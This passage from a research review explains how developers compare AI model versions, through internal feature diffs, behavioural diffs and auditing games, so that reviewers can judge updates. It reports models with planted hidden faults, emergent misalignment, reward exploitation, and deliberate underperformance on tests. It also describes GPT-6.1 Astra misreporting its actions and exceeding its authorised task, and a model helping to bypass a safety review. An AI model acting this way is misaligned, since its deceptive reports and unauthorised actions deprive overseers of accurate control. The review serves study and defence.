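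A feature exclusive to one model doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can presumably describe the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that matches Qwen's. The diff doesn't show whether a developer put the leaning there on purpose or it came from the training text.

### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Retraining a model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an internal diff to find out why. They trained copies of GPT-4o on thousands of incorrect answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the copy trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which a person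 checking the training data would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and measured how active each feature was before and after the retraining. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The first is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained copies behave better. Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text and that retraining on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones.

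*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account because it identifies the relevant part of the model's internal activity before any misaligned copy exists. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with a control retrained on good answers from the same subject, which cancels out feature changes caused only by the subject, such as medicine or law. A developer could make the same comparison between two candidates that differ in a single dataset.

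Wang and colleagues trained copies of the model on different mixes of correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on the 44 prompts. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was wrong. But the toxic persona feature was clearly more active at 5% incorrect data, when the copies still scored zero for misalignment. The researchers see this as a possible early warning.

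It could also be a false alarm. If the share of bad data never rises above 5%, the model may never misbehave, and a developer who blocked the release would have done so for nothing. But 44 prompts are too few to rule out rare misbehaviour, and another result supports the early-warning interpretation. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the main test and had a more active toxic persona feature, and further tests found that it had become more deceptive.

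Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could detect it reliably, and the retraining was short and narrow. When they ranked the features using only the training data, without prompts chosen to bring out the behaviour, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. Someone reading 100 labels might have spotted them, but choosing which features to test by steering would have been harder without a known behaviour to look for.

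Developers can also measure a trait without a dictionary of features. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted such vectors from Llama and used their crosscoder's shared features to translate them into Qwen's activations. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made it flatter users much as Llama did. A developer could track how far each new version moves along such a vector, but only for traits that someone has already named.

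### Traces that narrow training leaves

A still simpler method subtracts one version's activations from the other's on random text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues averaged this difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the finetuning. They interpreted the average by converting it into the words it most resembles and, separately, by adding a magnified copy of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

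For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A model that had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers began adding cats to a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The team gave a GPT-5 agent these readings for 33 narrowly trained models and asked it to work out each model's training objective. With five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The two agents described the objective precisely in 30% and 1% of cases, respectively. With the readings but no questions, the agent still identified the general objective in 82% of cases.

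So an internal diff can show what a model was trained on without a prompt that brings the behaviour out, which a behavioural diff can't do. The 33 models did not include the one that assumed its user was a woman, so we don't know whether these readings would have exposed that assumption. The researchers also found the trace when they compared the narrowly trained chat model with its base model, even though the two also differed by the broad training that makes a chat assistant. This suggests that a narrow correction made late in training could be visible even in a comparison with a much older version.

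Broad training leaves a much weaker trace than narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or none, and training on a whole field, such as medicine, left a partial one. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text to the narrow data weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and narrow data, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the general topic. The researchers think that a model trained only on examples about one subject learns to represent that subject constantly, whatever text it processes.

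This result weakens much of the other evidence for internal diffs. The sleeper agents, the ten models in Kassem's tests and the misaligned copies of GPT-4o all came from narrow training, whereas developers mix many kinds of data when they prepare a release. A method that finds the planted behaviour in all these models may be detecting an exaggerated version of the traces a real update leaves.

### What a diff of an ordinary release would contain

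Several researchers have suggested that an internal diff could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which presents the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to a general audience, lists this as one possible use. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the claim, and one finding in Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper counts against it. In preliminary experiments, their crosscoder struggled to compare a model with its own retrained copy, and that task is closer to checking a GPT-4o update than comparing Qwen with Llama is.

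Among the crosscoder's 131,072 features, the one closest to Llama's sycophancy vector had a similarity of only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. The crosscoder evidently had no single feature for sycophancy, so a diff might have shown a change in it only as small changes in several features with unrelated labels. A crosscoder trained on two versions of GPT-4o could represent sycophancy differently. Still, an autoencoder trained on the activation difference, or a sycophancy vector measured in both versions, seems more likely to catch that update.

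A crosscoder may also fail to flag a gradual shift in opinion, such as the rise in support for immigration from 10% to 15% of answers. Both versions write some supportive answers, so both presumably represent the idea, and a crosscoder would probably class it as shared. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in simulations that a shared concept looks exclusive only when the two models tend to activate it on different texts. When a concept does look exclusive, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in other contexts, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

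Methods that measure how active a feature is, such as the ranking by Wang and colleagues, are better suited to this kind of shift. They also avoid chance variation between answers, because both versions can read the same text. But developers can't yet tell from a change in activity how the answers will change. The graded series of checkpoints suggested earlier for measuring raters' thresholds could help with this too, but no published study appears to have measured features in such a series.

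The length of the list is another obstacle. Anthropic says one diff can surface thousands of exclusive features, only a small fraction of which may correspond to meaningful risks. At two minutes each, a person would need about 300 hours to read the roughly 9,000 exclusive features in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison. Language models can do the first sorting, but they also make mistakes. In the sleeper agent experiments, Claude failed to flag the most strongly changed feature in one model because the excerpts it received left out the tag that triggered the behaviour.

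Labels also need testing, because a feature that is active on a topic doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes about it. Jiralerspong and Bricken found clearly labelled features, such as one for the Falun Gong movement in Qwen, that had no consistent effect when they steered with them. Even when steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, the feature may not be active enough in normal use to explain a difference between two versions, so a reviewer would still need to compare the versions' ordinary answers.

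A newer kind of autoencoder may produce shorter and more useful lists of features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson average the activations over a whole answer before extracting features, so they don't get a separate list for every token. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9, the ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge rated the averaged features' description more complete 77% of the time, but those features were worse for picking out one particular answer from ten. This approach may suit values because they are properties of whole answers, but the researchers haven't yet used it to compare model versions.

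Developers have begun to use internal diffs on their own products. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says that Anthropic used model diffing to track how behaviour reflecting a model's awareness of being tested emerged during training. This compared checkpoints of one model to look for a type of behaviour that people had already identified. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which can compare models with different architectures and is meant to find unexpected differences, had not been applied to frontier models as of March 2026.

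## What reviewers can do with a diff

A diff is useful only if it helps reviewers make better decisions about the new version. Anthropic compares it to a software diff, which shows programmers the 50 lines that changed so they don't have to reread a million lines of code to approve an update. A list of differences between two model versions could likewise help reviewers concentrate on what is new.

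Unlike a programmer's diff, in which any unmarked line is the same as before, a diff between two models can miss real changes. It covers only the prompts or features that someone compared.

Written out in steps, the case for giving reviewers a diff is:

1. To approve a change knowingly, a reviewer has to know what the change is.
2. Reviewers working unaided often don't know.
3. A diff tells them.
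4. So reviewers with a diff can approve changes knowingly.

The conclusion follows only if reviewers judge a change well once they know about it. The first step is that they need to know about a change to make a good decision, which doesn't mean that knowing is enough. A reviewer could read an accurate description of a shift on immigration and still judge the shift badly.

### Trusting a test instead

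A doctor prescribes a new drug because it did well in trials, usually without fully knowing what it does in the body. A manager could approve a model version in the same way, and release decisions already depend heavily on tests that compare versions. OpenAI's system cards set a new model's scores beside an earlier one's. Outside bodies compare versions too. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

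OpenAI also relied on a comparison when it shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, before a planned October 2026 release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

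Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had also improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A developer that measured only completed tasks would have concluded that the model was better.

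Tests can therefore be enough to reject a version, since one serious regression justifies holding it back even if nobody knows what else has changed. Approval needs more, because good scores cover only what the tests measure. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A more defensible first step would be to say that a reviewer needs either to know what changed or to have a test that would have caught it.

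The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is poor evidence about human perception. The press accounts describe test results and don't mention what testers noticed in conversation. The faults were also easier to establish than a shift in opinion, because a developer can check an agent's report against a record of what it did.

The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch. But the company acted on its measurements, as it had in April 2025, so it is still unclear whether a tester's doubt could stop a release without measurements to support it.

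The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed, but not why. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause. A diff could help, because OpenAI already knows which behaviour to look for.

### What people find on their own

Expert testers sometimes notice changes without a diff, as OpenAI's did in April 2025. OpenAI employees also spotted GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors at once. This is a fair objection to the second step, but people can notice that something is off without knowing what has changed, and they also report differences that don't exist.

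*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest available test of how people compare texts with and without a difference pointed out to them. The researchers asked 50 people, recruited online, to compare two groups of ten short texts and describe any general differences. In one task, the texts described a doctor, and the groups differed in the doctor's gender. In the other, the texts were descriptions of an American harvest, with the crops in one group replaced by hand so that only the crops differed systematically. Each participant did one task with a hint, such as "maize, beans (more often in group 1)", and the other without.

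Without a hint, fewer than 60% of participants found the gender difference, and only 25% found the crop difference in the harvest task. In that task, 54% reported a difference that did not exist. Hints raised the success rate in both tasks, more so in the harvest task.

These results support the second step of the argument, at least for ordinary readers. Most participants were not AI specialists, so an experienced tester might do better. However, the texts were limited to about 30 words each, and Hedderich and colleagues expect the task to be harder with longer ones. Participants in a pilot study said ten texts per group was the most they could read carefully. A review panel comparing sets of 40 long answers would need to spread the reading over many sessions or people.

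The hints' benefit is weaker evidence for the third step, because every hint was correct and nearly gave away the answer. A real diff can contain false claims, so Kempf and colleagues advise checking the important ones by hand. The experiment didn't test whether people would reject a false hint. Participants also only had to describe differences, not decide whether any were acceptable.

Spotlight, the method that produced the hints, compares how often words and combinations of words occur in two sets of texts. It can reveal changes, such as a narrowing in the stories a model writes, that a reviewer would notice only by reading many texts. When asked for a story about a doctor called Li, Llama 2 wrote about a woman in 220 of 500 stories, and Llama 3.1 did so in 393. In stories about a farmer in Kenya, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the name Juma in 16 of 500, and GPT-4o mini used it in 310.

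### Finding a fault that someone has hidden

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams look for it without being told what it is. In a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the rewards used in training. In another game that year, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

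The first result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 100%. Unlike reviewers of an ordinary update, the players also know there is something to find. The game can't be repeated with the same people once they have learned the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to make repeated tests possible. The test models were 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included scepticism about AI regulation, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and deference to users who are wrong. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model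 with each of 13 combinations of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No other tool | 35.5% |
| A second model writing many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model writing many prompts and forcing the first words of each answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated test | 30.9% |
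| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries. One hidden behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, and human reviewers could make the same mistake.

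Reading a model's internals sometimes helped a great deal. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards the subject. But on the hardest models to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two points, and nine of twelve lowered it.

AuditBench tested AI agents, and none of their tools compared a model with its original, so the results apply only indirectly to human reviewers with a diff. The models they examined were also narrowly trained, which may make their faults easier to find than those of an ordinary release.

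*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at behaviour that nobody had planted. AI agents read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved their predictions. The readings changed some answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by others where they misled the agent or left out what mattered.

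All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games on models with planted behaviours, so success in such games may not carry over to ordinary updates. A developer has to find out whether reading a diff made reviewers' judgements more accurate, because a change in their judgements doesn't by itself show that the diff was useful.

### When a model writes the list

Even a reviewer who uses a diff perfectly can judge only the differences it lists. In many behavioural diffs, one language model both lists the differences and judges them, so it may leave out a slant that it shares with the new version. The reviewer then gets a tidy report that lacks the most important difference, and may be more confident than someone who had no report.

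Using a method with different blind spots reduces this risk. Hedderich and colleagues' tool finds patterns statistically, without a language model, so its results don't depend on a judge's opinions. But it is less sensitive to meaning. In one test, it missed a rise in the share of male doctors from 50% to 60%, though it detected larger rises. A simpler counting method found that shift, but on a harder test its top results were words such as "to" and "you".

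Reviewers can also check some of the pairs of answers that the software did not flag. If a missed shift appears in 5% of those pairs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example. The reviewer still has to recognise it, which is harder for someone who shares the judge's view.

With these precautions, a weaker form of the third step holds. A diff shows reviewers some of the changes, but a short list is not evidence that little has changed.

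### Judging a change that one agrees with

The evidence on whether people judge slant well once they have help seeing it comes from news, not from model versions. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) tested six visual aids on 214 Americans. Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of the aids or with none. They then read six statements about abortion without any aid and clicked on the words they considered biased. Three researchers had marked the biased words beforehand, though their independent markings agreed only moderately (alpha = 0.47).

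Participants could tell biased words from neutral ones, but not well (average d′ = 1.08). They marked only about a third of the words that the researchers had marked. People who had practised with biased words highlighted in the text did best. Their d′ was 0.25 higher than that of people who had no aid, after adjusting for differences between the groups. They marked 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% for people who had no aid, and a larger share of their marks were correct.

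Another aid, a gauge with zones for low, medium and high bias, also led people to mark more biased words, but d′ did not rise significantly, so they may only have learned to mark more words. People who saw a plain bar with the same percentage but no labels found statements less biased than people who saw no aid did. Hinterreiter suggests that readers took a half-empty bar to mean "not biased". A diff report that gives only a percentage could reassure managers in the same way, so the report should show the old version's figure next to the new one and link to the answers behind both.

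Liberals and conservatives were both worse at detecting bias (lower d′) in statements that matched their politics. Compared with moderates, the drop was about as large as the gain from highlighting. Liberals rated statements they agreed with as more biased overall but were worse at identifying the biased words, so they seem to have noticed a slant they couldn't locate.

The experiment measured word choice in isolated statements. Its sample leaned liberal, so the result for conservatives is less certain. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that reviewers judge a change well once they can see it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who recognised a chatbot's bias also seemed no less influenced by it than those who did not. This is another reason to include reviewers who disagree about the subject, even if they all have the same accurate diff.

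### Designing the review

The evidence favours showing reviewers the diff after they have formed their own impressions. They would first read answers from both versions without knowing which is which, and write down what differs. They would then read the diff and look for examples of its claims. This order protects them from the mistake of the AI agents that read summaries and stopped exploring. The developer should ask separately whether each change is an improvement, and wait until the reviewers have answered before revealing which version is new and which changes it intended.

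The developer can save reading time by showing reviewers mostly pairs in which the versions disagree. In the invented example where support for immigration rises from 10% to 15% of answers, 37.5% of pairs contain different stances, and the new version is more favourable in 56% of those. Detecting that imbalance with 80% power takes about 540 differing pairs. Reviewers would have to read about 1,450 randomly chosen pairs to find that many.

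This selection exaggerates how much the versions differ, because two answers from the same version also disagree 34% of the time in this example. The developer should mix in pairs of answers from the old version alone, chosen by the same rule, so that reviewers have a baseline. It should also use an ordinary sample, not the selected pairs, to estimate how common a change is.

Before anyone acts on a claim in the diff, someone should test it by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' software does this automatically, collecting 30 answers to each prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a program's random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. After the software renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

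In another case, a model was willing to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the software traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A reviewer could check whether a new version sides with employers by swapping the roles in a dispute and running both versions again. A full investigation costs roughly $1 to $2, so a developer could afford to check every important claim.

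A developer can measure how much reviewers miss by planting differences. It can edit a detail in some answers, as Hedderich and colleagues did with the crops, or use a copy of the model with a known shift, as in AuditBench. It also needs unchanged controls to measure false alarms. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted changes and wrongly flag 20% of the controls, their d′ is about 1.1.

Incidental cues must not identify the planted material. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes the precautions for a test in which GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical prediction programs. The researchers added each flaw inside the tool that GPT-6 Astra used to query a program, removed details from error messages that might have exposed the flaw, and checked that flawed and clean programs responded in the same form. They also recorded every query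 and looked for attempts to inspect the tool itself. For human reviewers, the equivalent is to give planted and ordinary answers the same length, layout and order of presentation.

The hit rate on planted changes can also be used to estimate roughly how many real changes reviewers missed. Suppose a developer plants 20 changes and reviewers find 12, or 60%. If they also find nine real changes, the best estimate is that there were 15 real changes in all and reviewers missed six. With only 20 planted changes, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which puts the total between 11 and 25. The estimate also assumes that real changes are as easy to find as planted ones. Planted changes are usually more conspicuous, so reviewers probably missed more than six.
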